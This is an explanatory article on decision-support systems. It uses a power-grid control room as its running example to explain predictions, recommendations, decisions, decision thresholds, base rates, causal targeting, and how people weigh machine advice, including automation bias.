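# How human-AI workflows divide predictions, recommendations and decisions in high-stakes settings

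## What predictions, recommendations and decisions are

A decision-support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to people who then decide. Hospitals, police forces, armies and power grid operators use them. Some contain AI, and others run on rules that engineers wrote by hand. In principle, the system estimates what is true or what will happen and may also suggest what to do, and then a person with the proper authority commits the organisation to a course of action. Whether the work is divided this way in practice is a question for psychology, engineering and law, which sometimes use different terms for the same things.

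### A power line near its limit

The control room of an electricity transmission company is a simple example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. The thermal properties of a high-voltage line's materials limit how much power it can carry, and engineers track how close the line is to that limit with a loading ratio. A ratio near one means that the line is near its thermal limit, and a persistent overload may disconnect it (*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, 2026). The power then shifts to the remaining lines and may overload those too, which the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists among the basic constraints on operators. In the worst case, a chain of such failures ends in a large-scale blackout (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*,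 2025).

Operators can relieve a strained power line by paying generators to change their output, which is expensive. They can also re-route the power by disconnecting or reconnecting a line, or by splitting a busbar, the conductor inside a substation where several lines meet. Switching costs almost nothing, but the number of possible combinations is enormous, so software helps operators search them.

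Suppose a model in the control room uses the weather forecast, expected demand and the current state of the grid to predict that a certain line has an 8% chance of overloading this afternoon. The system recommends splitting a busbar at a nearby substation, which would push some of the flow onto other lines. The operator on shift considers the prediction and the recommendation, then decides whether to order the switching or leave the grid alone. The operator is the decision owner, the named person with the authority to decide and the duty to answer for the decision.

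The 8% is invented, but the workflow resembles a real one. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. On the evening before a given day, the software uses forecasts to recommend plans for reconfiguring substations so that lines stay within their limits. A human operator, who may know something the computation left out, chooses the plan.

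### Three kinds of output

Two public bodies have defined the outputs of AI systems in terms that many others now use. One is the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (OECD, 2024) illustrates predictions, recommendations and decisions with a car's driver-assist system. The system might predict that a patch of pixels in its camera image is a pedestrian, recommend braking, or decide to brake and apply the brakes itself.

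The pedestrian is already there, so a "prediction" in this sense need not be about the future. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which help companies work out whether the EU's AI Act covers their software, define a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known values supplied to the system. This definition covers both an 8% chance of an overload this afternoon and an estimate of the present load on a line whose meter has failed.

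Recommendations, for the Commission, are suggestions of specific actions, products or services. Some of them are potential decisions, such as a candidate to hire, which people will then evaluate. Decisions are conclusions or choices that a system makes in a fully automated process. That last definition is narrower than ordinary speech, since it covers only what machines decide. The operator's order to split the busbar is a decision too, and a wider definition has room for both: a decision is the choice that commits an organisation to an action, whether a person or a system makes it. (The Commission also lists a fourth output, content, meaning generated text, images and the like. A generated text may of course convey any of the other three.)

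The guidelines state that if recommendations "are automatically applied, they become decisions". If the transmission company connects its software directly to the substation, for example, the suggested switching happens without anyone's approval. The same model produces the same line of text, but that text is now a decision because it takes effect automatically. The category therefore depends on the workflow around a model as much as on the model, and nobody can determine it from the software alone.

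The OECD and the Commission seem to contradict each other about predictions. The OECD ranks outputs by autonomy, with predictions as the least autonomous and decisions as the most. The Commission writes that predictions "require the least human involvement", but one would normally expect the least autonomous output to need the most.

Both statements can be true if they concern human involvement in different steps. The model can produce the 8% every few minutes with no human effort at the time. Getting from the 8% to an open switch takes much more effort, because somebody has to judge whether 8% is a lot, find a remedy, think about its side effects and give the order. The OECD's ranking concerns the steps between the output and its effect on the world. The Commission's remark makes sense if it concerns producing the output.

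That reading is charitable, and the Commission does not offer it. Even on that reading, it is hard to see how a prediction could involve people less than a decision, which the Commission describes as producing its outcome "without any human intervention". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the legal effect of the labels is a separate matter. The OECD's ranking is more helpful for describing a workflow because it tracks how much work remains for a person after the output arrives.

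### Four stages, each with its own level

Human-factors researchers were making similar distinctions long before AI law existed. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four classes of function, all of which occur in the control room: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation.

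| Stage | In the control room | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Meters and weather services deliver data; software sorts the alarms | Data, before any estimate |
| Information analysis | The model puts the chance of an overload at 8% | Prediction |
| Decision and action selection | The system proposes splitting a busbar; the operator, or the system, settles on an action | Recommendation or decision |
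| Action implementation | The switch opens | The decision takes effect |

Recommendation and decision both belong to the third stage, and they differ in their level of automation. The level is the share of a function that the computer performs, from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman and his co-authors set out ten levels for this stage. At the first, the computer offers no help. At the levels above that, it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. Above that, it acts and reports afterwards, and at the tenth, it ignores the human.

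The sixth step shows that a recommendation can be hard to distinguish from a decision. Suppose the software will split the busbar in two minutes unless the operator objects. If the operator is on the telephone and does nothing, they have let the software decide. But an operator who was watching closely may have stayed silent because they agreed with the software, and the log would look the same.

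Each stage has its own level of automation, so a single figure for the whole system will usually mislead. A control room might automate its measurements and forecasts almost completely, leave the choice of remedy to a person, and then let a computer run the whole switching sequence. Leyli-abadi and colleagues use the term "AI-assisted full human control" for systems in which the AI does much of the acquisition and analysis, and possibly the selection as well, while a human carries out the action. They include GridOptions in this category. The term accurately describes the fourth stage, action, but the human may not do most of the thinking that leads up to it.

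In an exchange with David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models like this one, which rest on a theory of how people process information, may not describe what operators actually do in complex systems. They want research to move away from constrained, artificial tasks and toward the problems of real operating environments. Their objection counts against using the stages to forecast how operators will perform, but much less against using them to describe who does what. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and they made the effects on human performance the first test of any design.

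### In, on and out of the loop

Military writing, and increasingly writing in other fields, uses a rougher scale with three levels. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes it, drawing on the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the operator can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement. With the human out of the loop, once someone has activated the weapon, it selects and engages targets without further intervention.

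The scale also applies to the grid. The operator is in the loop if switching waits for approval, and on the loop if it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Protective relays, which trip an endangered line within a fraction of a second, leave the operator out of the loop, and did so for decades before anyone talked about AI in control rooms.

"The loop" is ambiguous because it may refer to any of several loops. *Principles into Practice*, a work on military AI ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. A human is in the loop when the pilot decides to launch the missile, but out of the loop when it guides itself to the target. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, suggest that it may be time to abandon the terms for autonomous weapons because, they argue, the terms falsely imply continuous human oversight. If the terms are kept, they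 are clear only when the speaker names the step, as in "a human in the loop for the launch" or "for the approval of a switching plan".

### Why the label does not settle who decides

Advice can become a decision when software applies it automatically. It can also become one without any change to the software or the rules, when the people who receive it habitually accept it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), addresses organisations that think they have no automated decisions because a person signs off each one. The EDPS argues that if the person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. This tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence is called automation bias.

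The briefing's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which the police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. HART sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls the tool's output a recommendation, but by the definitions above it was a prediction, because "moderate risk" describes a person's estimated risk and names no action. Still, the risk categories guided whether officers charged a suspect or released them onto a rehabilitation programme. When a category points to a course of action in this way, the person reading it has little need for a separate recommendation.

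The case is weaker evidence of deference than it looks, because officers who judged every suspect independently would also agree often with a tool that was often right. To tell who was deciding, one would need to know what the officers did when the tool was wrong. The EDPS proposes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should by default treat the system as though it ran on its own, and supervise it accordingly. It does not claim that every decision-support system is an automated decision-maker.

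A third route is through the options a system leaves out. GridOptions covers nine controllable substations and considers only configurations with at most three open busbar couplers, the switches that join or separate the parts of a substation. It filters these, groups the remaining plans, and presents some 20 to 30 for the day, from which the operator chooses freely. Nobody could read through every possibility, and Viebahn and colleagues report that the tool's plans improve significantly on those the operators already knew. But the engineers who designed the tool made part of the choice in advance, because they excluded any plan with four open couplers from the operator's list.

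### False alarms, misses and calibration

Whoever makes the decision will sometimes rely on a wrong estimate, and false alarms and misses have different consequences. A false alarm is a warning of something that does not happen or is not there. A miss is an event or object that the system fails to flag.

In an invented example, a model examines 1,000 cases, each covering one line on one afternoon, and 20 of them would end in an overload if nobody intervened. The base rate, or the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is therefore 2%. The system issues 60 warnings, of which 16 are right, so it misses 4 overloads and raises 44 false alarms. Those false alarms make up about 4.5% of the 980 harmless cases but nearly three-quarters of the warnings. An engineer who quotes the first figure and an operator who complains about the second are describing the same system, and the two figures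 differ so much because the base rate is low.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the model is well calibrated, the line overloads in about 8 of every 100 cases where the model gives an 8% probability. A single afternoon, with or without an overload, cannot show that the figure was wrong. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave a probability of 2% in every one of the 1,000 cases above would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the operator choose which line to watch.

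Predictions are harder to check once people act on them. If the operator splits the busbar and the line stays cool, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the switching may have prevented the overload. Grid engineers can rerun the afternoon in a simulator with the busbar left whole and see what the line would have carried. The Durham police could not simulate what a suspect they had put in custody would have done if released.

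## How a prediction is turned into a recommendation

Software that predicts an 8% chance of a power line overloading can't recommend splitting a busbar until somebody decides how high the chance must be to justify it. This threshold is the probability above which a system advises or takes an action, and decision theory has a short formula for it.

### The threshold rule

Suppose the operator can either re-route power or leave the grid alone, and the line either will or will not overload without re-routing. Two of the four combinations are mistakes. Re-routing power from a line that would not have overloaded causes a loss of C_false. Leaving the grid alone when the line then overloads causes a loss of C_miss, which is usually much larger.

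| | Line would overload | Line would stay within its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Re-route | 0 | C_false |
| Leave alone | C_miss | 0 |

Let p be the probability of an overload. Re-routing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Leaving the grid alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Re-routing is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

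p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The company can measure the two costs in any unit, because only their ratio affects the threshold. Suppose it sets the cost of needless switching at 1 and the cost of a missed overload at 19. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, so a forecast of 8% leads to a recommendation to re-route. At that forecast, re-routing has an expected cost of 0.92 (0.92 × 1), and leaving the grid alone has an expected cost of 1.52 (0.08 × 19).

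Now suppose maintenance work has left the substation with little in reserve. Splitting its busbar unnecessarily is then more serious, so the company raises C_false to 3. The threshold rises to 3/22, or 13.6%, and the same forecast now leads to the recommendation "leave it".

The forecast is 8% in both cases, but the company changed its view of how bad it is to switch needlessly. It could not have used a better weather model to decide whether to make that change. Every recommendation of this kind contains a value judgement, and someone in the organisation has to be responsible for it. An operator who sees only the word "re-route" cannot tell how bad the company considered each possible mistake. People may also react differently to advice than to a bare probability.

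In practice, it is not always clear who set a threshold. US courts use a score called the Public Safety Assessment to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss court or commit a new crime, and a widely circulated matrix converts the scores into release conditions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that it is unclear how the matrix's thresholds were chosen. They also point out that a threshold may come from a budget rather than from weighing the consequences of errors. If a crew can inspect only ten lines a day, the threshold falls at the tenth-riskiest line, so whoever set the size of the crew has in effect set the threshold.

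The formula assumes that the aim is to minimise average cost, which suits a choice repeated every afternoon better than a single decision that risks a blackout. It also assumes that correct choices cost nothing, although switching has some cost even when it is needed. To include that cost, suppose switching costs c every time and an overload costs L. The operator should then switch when p × L is greater than c, so the threshold is c/L. With c at 1 and L at 20, the threshold is again 5%, because the 19 in the first version was the loss from an overload (20) minus the cost of the switching that would have prevented it (1).

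The assumption that acting prevents the harm is much harder to fix, and much of the criticism of risk scores is really about this assumption.

### When the thing being looked for is rare

Many systems give the user a flag instead of a probability, so the user has to work out p given the flag. Suppose the transmission company photographs its insulators from a drone and uses software to find cracked ones. The software flags 90% of the cracked insulators (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the sound ones (its specificity). One insulator in a hundred is cracked.

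Among 10,000 insulators, 100 are cracked and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. That makes 1,080 flags, of which 90 are real, or about 8%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one line:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083.

Software that is "90% accurate" is therefore wrong in eleven flags out of twelve. A flag is still useful because it raises the chance of a crack from 1% to about 8%. Whether to send a crew depends on the costs, as before. If the threshold is 5%, the company should respond to every flag, even though most trips will find no crack. At a threshold of 13.6%, it should not send a crew because of a flag alone.

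The same software's flags would be correct half the time if one insulator in ten were cracked, but less than 1% of the time if one in a thousand were. A rule that works in one place can therefore fail in another where only the base rate differs. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the Public Safety Assessment as an example. The assessment's developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions, but in some places where it is used, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The thresholds there are badly miscalibrated, so courts detain too many people.

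When a model is weak, the choice of threshold can accomplish little, because the cases it flags differ little from the cases it doesn't. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Alerts given at random to 18% of patients would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, and the tool caught 33%. An alert thus less than doubled the estimated chance of sepsis, whereas a flag from the imaginary insulator software multiplies the chance of a crack by eight.

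### Machines predict, people judge

The formula separates p, which a model can estimate, from the two costs, which it takes as given. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) builds an economic theory on this split. It describes a decision as the choice of an action x whose payoff, u(x, θ), depends on an unknown state of the world, θ. Prediction supplies information about θ, and judgement, which the paper deliberately defines narrowly, is the work of finding out u. Standard decision theory assumes that the decision-maker already knows u, but in this theory a person has to spend time and effort discovering it.

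A simple example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. The choice is obvious if the bank knows whether the transaction is fraudulent, but if it has only a probability, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with approving a fraudulent transaction. In radiology, software might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone must then work out the value of doing a biopsy, and of doing nothing, in each of the three cases.

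In their model, better prediction often makes human judgement more valuable. Without a prediction, a person may have to think through the payoffs in states that never arise. A machine that identifies the state in advance saves that effort, so when judgement is slow, improving either prediction or judgement raises the value of the other. The two become substitutes when judgement is quick enough that the person would have thought through every state anyway.

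Machine prediction has improved. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus outscored a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

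But when is a prediction, plus known payoffs, all that a decision needs? Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Write X for the action, Y for the outcome (rain) and π for the payoff. The effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

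dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X).

The term ∂π/∂X is the direct benefit of the action. Its size depends on Y, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The term in brackets is the benefit from changing Y, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so the term in brackets is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance has no benefit apart from any rain it causes, so the term in brackets is its entire benefit.

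Kleinberg and colleagues think that umbrella problems are common and neglected. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which costs about $15,000, requires months of painful recovery, and is worthwhile only if the patient lives long enough to benefit. They trained a model on insurance claims from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They excluded the first month because the operation itself may cause those deaths, which would have made the problem partly causal. About 4% of all patients died in that window, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, they reassigned that tenth's operations to eligible patients of middling risk who had not had one. This would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million, but it would also have postponed surgery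 for 38,533 people who would have lived.

### Choosing what to predict

Wang and colleagues doubt that umbrella problems are common. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples of machine learning that predicts people's futures to make decisions about them, and studied eight closely. They found none where the best intervention could be identified without causal modelling.

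Wang and colleagues object, among other things, that in the surgery example nearly four people would lose an operation for each futile one averted, and that nobody asked patients whether this was acceptable. The count is less damning than it sounds, because in the simulation every one of those operations goes to somebody else who will probably live to benefit from it, and the objection leaves that person out. They concede that their objection would be weaker if the model reallocated only the riskiest 1% of operations.

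Their stronger objection is that the model treats all patients at a given risk as having the same amount to gain. Kleinberg and colleagues partly anticipated this. They found that visits to doctors for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted mortality, which is indirect evidence that the riskiest patients did not need the surgery more. But they also used clinical studies of recovery to set twelve months as the survival time at which an operation becomes worthwhile, and applied it to everyone. A patient might reasonably want the operation for ten months with less pain. The twelve-month cutoff is a value judgement built into the prediction before anyone sets a risk threshold.

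Choosing other targets involves larger judgements that are harder to see. ImpactPro, a product of the US company Optum, helps health systems choose patients for an extra-care programme meant for people with great medical need. But as Wang and colleagues explain, the software predicts healthcare costs. Patients who have trouble getting care cost less than their illnesses would suggest, so the software underestimates their need. Liu and colleagues argue against seeing this as a naive mistake, because hospitals have cost data from billing insurers and few of them collect data for future modellers. In *Beyond End Predictions*, Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar complaint about decision-support tools in general. They think developers build these tools around a single model with readily available data mainly because it is convenient.

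On the grid, "overload" could likewise mean that the line exceeds its limit for a moment, that it disconnects, or that customers lose their supply. The chance on a given afternoon may be 8% for the first of these and a tiny fraction of that for the last. The costs used to set the threshold must be those of the event being predicted. If an engineer combines the probability of a brief overload with the cost of a blackout, the threshold will be far too low, and the software will recommend switching almost every day.

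Some considerations cannot be captured by any prediction target. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US health workers were among the first to receive them, partly because of their risk and partly, Wang and colleagues argue, as a just reward for having put themselves in danger for months. A model that ranked people by their risk of death would have left out the second reason.

People exercise judgement before the machine predicts, when they choose the target, as well as afterwards. This weakens the simple version of the economists' division of labour, in which judgement comes only after prediction. Some economists would accept much of this. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of judges' decisions, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that the value of machine learning depends on being clear about how predictions lead to decisions and on specifying what the payoffs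 cover. Wang and colleagues go much further and would treat such systems as illegitimate until their developers justify them. Their conclusion is about decisions on individual people, who can be wronged and may want to appeal. Those concerns don't apply to a power line, but its operator still needs to know which event the 8% probability refers to.

### The causal gap

The threshold rule assumed that acting prevents the harm. If acting prevents only a share e of the overloads that would otherwise happen, the threshold becomes c / (e × L). With the cost of switching still at 1 and the cost of an overload still at 20, splitting the busbar might prevent only half of the overloads. The threshold would then double from 5% to 10%, and the recommendation for the 8% forecast would change to "leave it".

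Suppose a second line has only a 6% chance of overloading, but switching would certainly prevent it. Its threshold is still 5%, so the software should recommend switching for this line but not for the first, riskier one. Ranking the lines by risk would wrongly give priority to the first.

Liu and colleagues formally distinguish targeting risk from targeting effects. Let Y(0) be the outcome without the intervention, Y(1) the outcome with it, and X what is known about the case. A system that targets risk recommends acting when the expected value of Y(0), given X, is above a threshold. A system that targets effects recommends acting when the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0), given X, is above a threshold. Their recommendations can differ when the people at greatest risk are not those the intervention would help most. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is very likely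 to drop out because of a planned move to another city. Tutoring will do little for that student but may do a lot for a lower-risk student who is struggling with the work.

The same risk score can support one action and not another. Courts use predictions of missed hearings and new offences both to detain defendants and to put them on supervised release. Detention prevents most new offences while it lasts, but it severely restricts the defendant's liberty. Supervised release may mean electronic monitoring, as in Cook County, Illinois, or counselling and social services, as in a pilot programme in Queens, New York. The evidence on whether it works is mixed, and close monitoring can worsen a defendant's record by revealing technical breaches of the monitoring conditions. A high risk score is therefore poor evidence that supervised release will help.

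Past interventions also distort the risk estimates. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned to rate patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. These patients were readmitted less often because doctors had tended to send them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A grid model could go wrong in the same way. If operators have always split the busbar on hot, windless afternoons, the records will show few overloads on such afternoons, and a model trained on those records may rate that weather as low-risk.

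To estimate an effect from past cases, analysts need similar cases that received different treatment, with no hidden reason for the difference. Randomised trials meet the second condition by design, but court records may not, because a judge may have detained one defendant and released another based on demeanour that nobody recorded. Even when analysts have estimated effects, users may not want the results. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored software that recommended employment programmes based on their estimated effects.

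Control-room simulators can supply both the prediction and the causal effect, so the threshold rule is far safer for switching than for bail.

A housing agency may still choose to target risk, helping the most vulnerable people first even if others would gain more from the same help. Liu and colleagues accept this as a legitimate aim, but they want the agency to state it openly and find out how much benefit it gives up.

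### Advice without a stated threshold

Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, apart from some rudimentary experiments, AI had no way to infer people's payoffs. People now ask language models whether to accept a treatment or make an investment, and the models answer. Any such answer involves some judgment of how bad the possible outcomes are, even when neither the user nor the developer has specified one. Since there is no threshold to inspect, researchers have to test the models' answers, for example by checking whether the advice stays the same when only the wording of the question changes.

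Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights, each with a chance of success of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. One version gave the chance of success and another the chance of failure, so that "80% chance of success" became "20% chance of not succeeding". A neutral version brought the total to 2,880 prompts. Seven models had to answer each prompt with yes, no or uncertain.

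The answer changed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of comparisons. The rate ranged from about 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain", and the most common pair of answers was "uncertain" when the question described success and "no" when it described failure. "Uncertain" is a defensible answer to a question that omits the costs, but it should be equally defensible in both versions.

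Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, two answers to the same prompt differed about 7% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions differed about 34% of the time. Telling the models to focus on the underlying probabilities reduced the gain-loss difference to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced it to 6.7%, about the level of random variation.

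Zhang and colleagues separate consistency from quality, since a model can consistently give bad advice. Their scenarios are synthetic, and most do not specify the costs, so nobody can say whether "yes" at 60% was correct. The comparison with the threshold rule is still useful for the control room, because software that calculates p and checks it against a stored threshold gives the same recommendation for an 8% chance of an overload as for a 92% chance of none. An engineer who disagrees can look up the costs used to set the threshold.

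## How people weigh advice from a machine

An engineer can look up the threshold stored in a control room's software, but not how much weight the operator will give to the recommendation. Operators may accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance). Experiments have found both, and different circumstances often encourage each.

### The weight of advice

Psychologists usually study advice by asking for the same number twice. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise their own. The weight of advice is how far they move, as a share of the distance to the advice:

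weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright. Suppose the operator thinks a line has a 2% chance of overloading, sees the model's estimate of 8%, and settles on 4%. The weight is (4 − 2)/(8 − 2), or one-third. If the threshold for re-routing power is 5%, the operator leaves the grid alone, although the model's estimate would have justified re-routing.

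In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 results from 129 datasets and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice. The usual benchmark is 0.5, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates cancels some of their error. Psychologists call the shortfall egocentric discounting. The true shortfall may be larger, since Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights went unpublished, and experimenters normally record a move away from the advice as zero.

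The benchmark of 0.5 applies only when the adviser is as accurate as the person. If the two make independent errors with no systematic bias, the best weight is

w = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_a²),

where σ_h is the typical size of the person's error and σ_a that of the adviser's. An adviser who is twice as accurate deserves a weight of 0.8. The table shows the typical error that results from the average weight of 0.39 and from the best weight.

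| Person's error alone | Adviser's error alone | Error at a weight of 0.39 | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Discounting advice barely reduces accuracy when the adviser and the person advised are equally accurate. When the adviser is twice as accurate, a person who gives the advice a weight of 0.39 does better than they would alone but worse than if they had copied it. Good forecasting software often has this advantage over its users.

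One explanation for why people discount advice is anchoring, in which they start from their first estimate and adjust too little. Another is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes both and notes that they are compatible. A third explanation, that people overestimate their own ability relative to the adviser's, fits the evidence less well. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants still favoured their own judgement when the experimenters had told them how accurate they and the adviser were. On average, they missed out on 13% of the accuracy they could have gained from the advice.

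People can also anchor on the machine's answer if they see it before forming their own, so the order of steps in a workflow matters. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from decision-support software significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms, at every level of experience.

### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose its forecasts over a human's, even though the algorithm was more accurate on average. Participants who had not seen these mistakes chose its forecasts more often than their own or another person's. Psychologists have long believed that people discount advice from machines more than advice from other people, and the study gave this belief its usual name, algorithm aversion, although its findings were narrower. Logg,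 Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complain that other researchers cite the study as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

Logg and colleagues tested the general claim by changing only the label on the advice. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, and then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164). Some read that the figure was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had computed it from those guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.30 with the human label and 0.45 with the algorithm label. People also preferred the algorithm's advice when they predicted the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. Researchers asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment had expected aversion to the algorithm.

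"Appreciation" is relative here, because even at 0.45 people gave the algorithm's estimate less weight than their own. The effect also weakened when participants had to choose between the two estimates. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

The two findings are compatible. People may trust a machine at first, then give up on it after seeing it make an error they would have forgiven in themselves. This is a problem when machines warn of rare events, because most such warnings are false alarms. An operator who has sent crews to eleven flagged insulators that turned out to be undamaged may no longer trust the flag on a twelfth that is cracked.

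### Automation bias

Participants in the advice-taking experiments usually have to form a view before they see the advice, but people who monitor instruments with the help of software may never form one. For them, automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. They make an error of omission when they fail to respond to a problem because the software did not flag it. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the software despite contrary evidence, or without checking it.

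In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while pressing buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

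Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They evidently did not check the aid reliably even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 82% on average when the true figure was 94%.

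The aid still improved the overall score. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. Those with the aid got about eleven more events right when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. If all errors are equally bad, the aid is worth having. But in the earlier control-room example, a missed overload was 19 times as bad as needless switching. When errors differ that much, a few extra misses could outweigh many small gains.

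The participants were students in a laboratory, who would not have to explain to a supervisor why they had ignored the aid. Their aid also gave instructions, and people may respond differently to a display that only shows the state of the world. But evidence from medicine suggests a similar balance of gains and losses. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI images. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias. By that estimate, automation bias caused fewer than two errors per 100 readings, while AI added about nine correct readings.

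It is hard to train people out of automation bias. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Having a co-pilot made no difference, perhaps because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission. It is probably easier to remember to check an instruction on the screen than to look for a problem the aid has not flagged.

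Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They linked it to attention, because people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their time. Skitka's training result is a little more hopeful, but even the best-trained group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. BrainFacts also reports a hiring study in which reminding users that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. Making someone responsible for a decision may be necessary for other reasons, but it will not by itself make that person check the evidence.

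### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether understanding AI helps people rely on it appropriately. They studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a suggestion, which the experimenters attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

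Participants with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after a suggestion from the algorithm. The chance was 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

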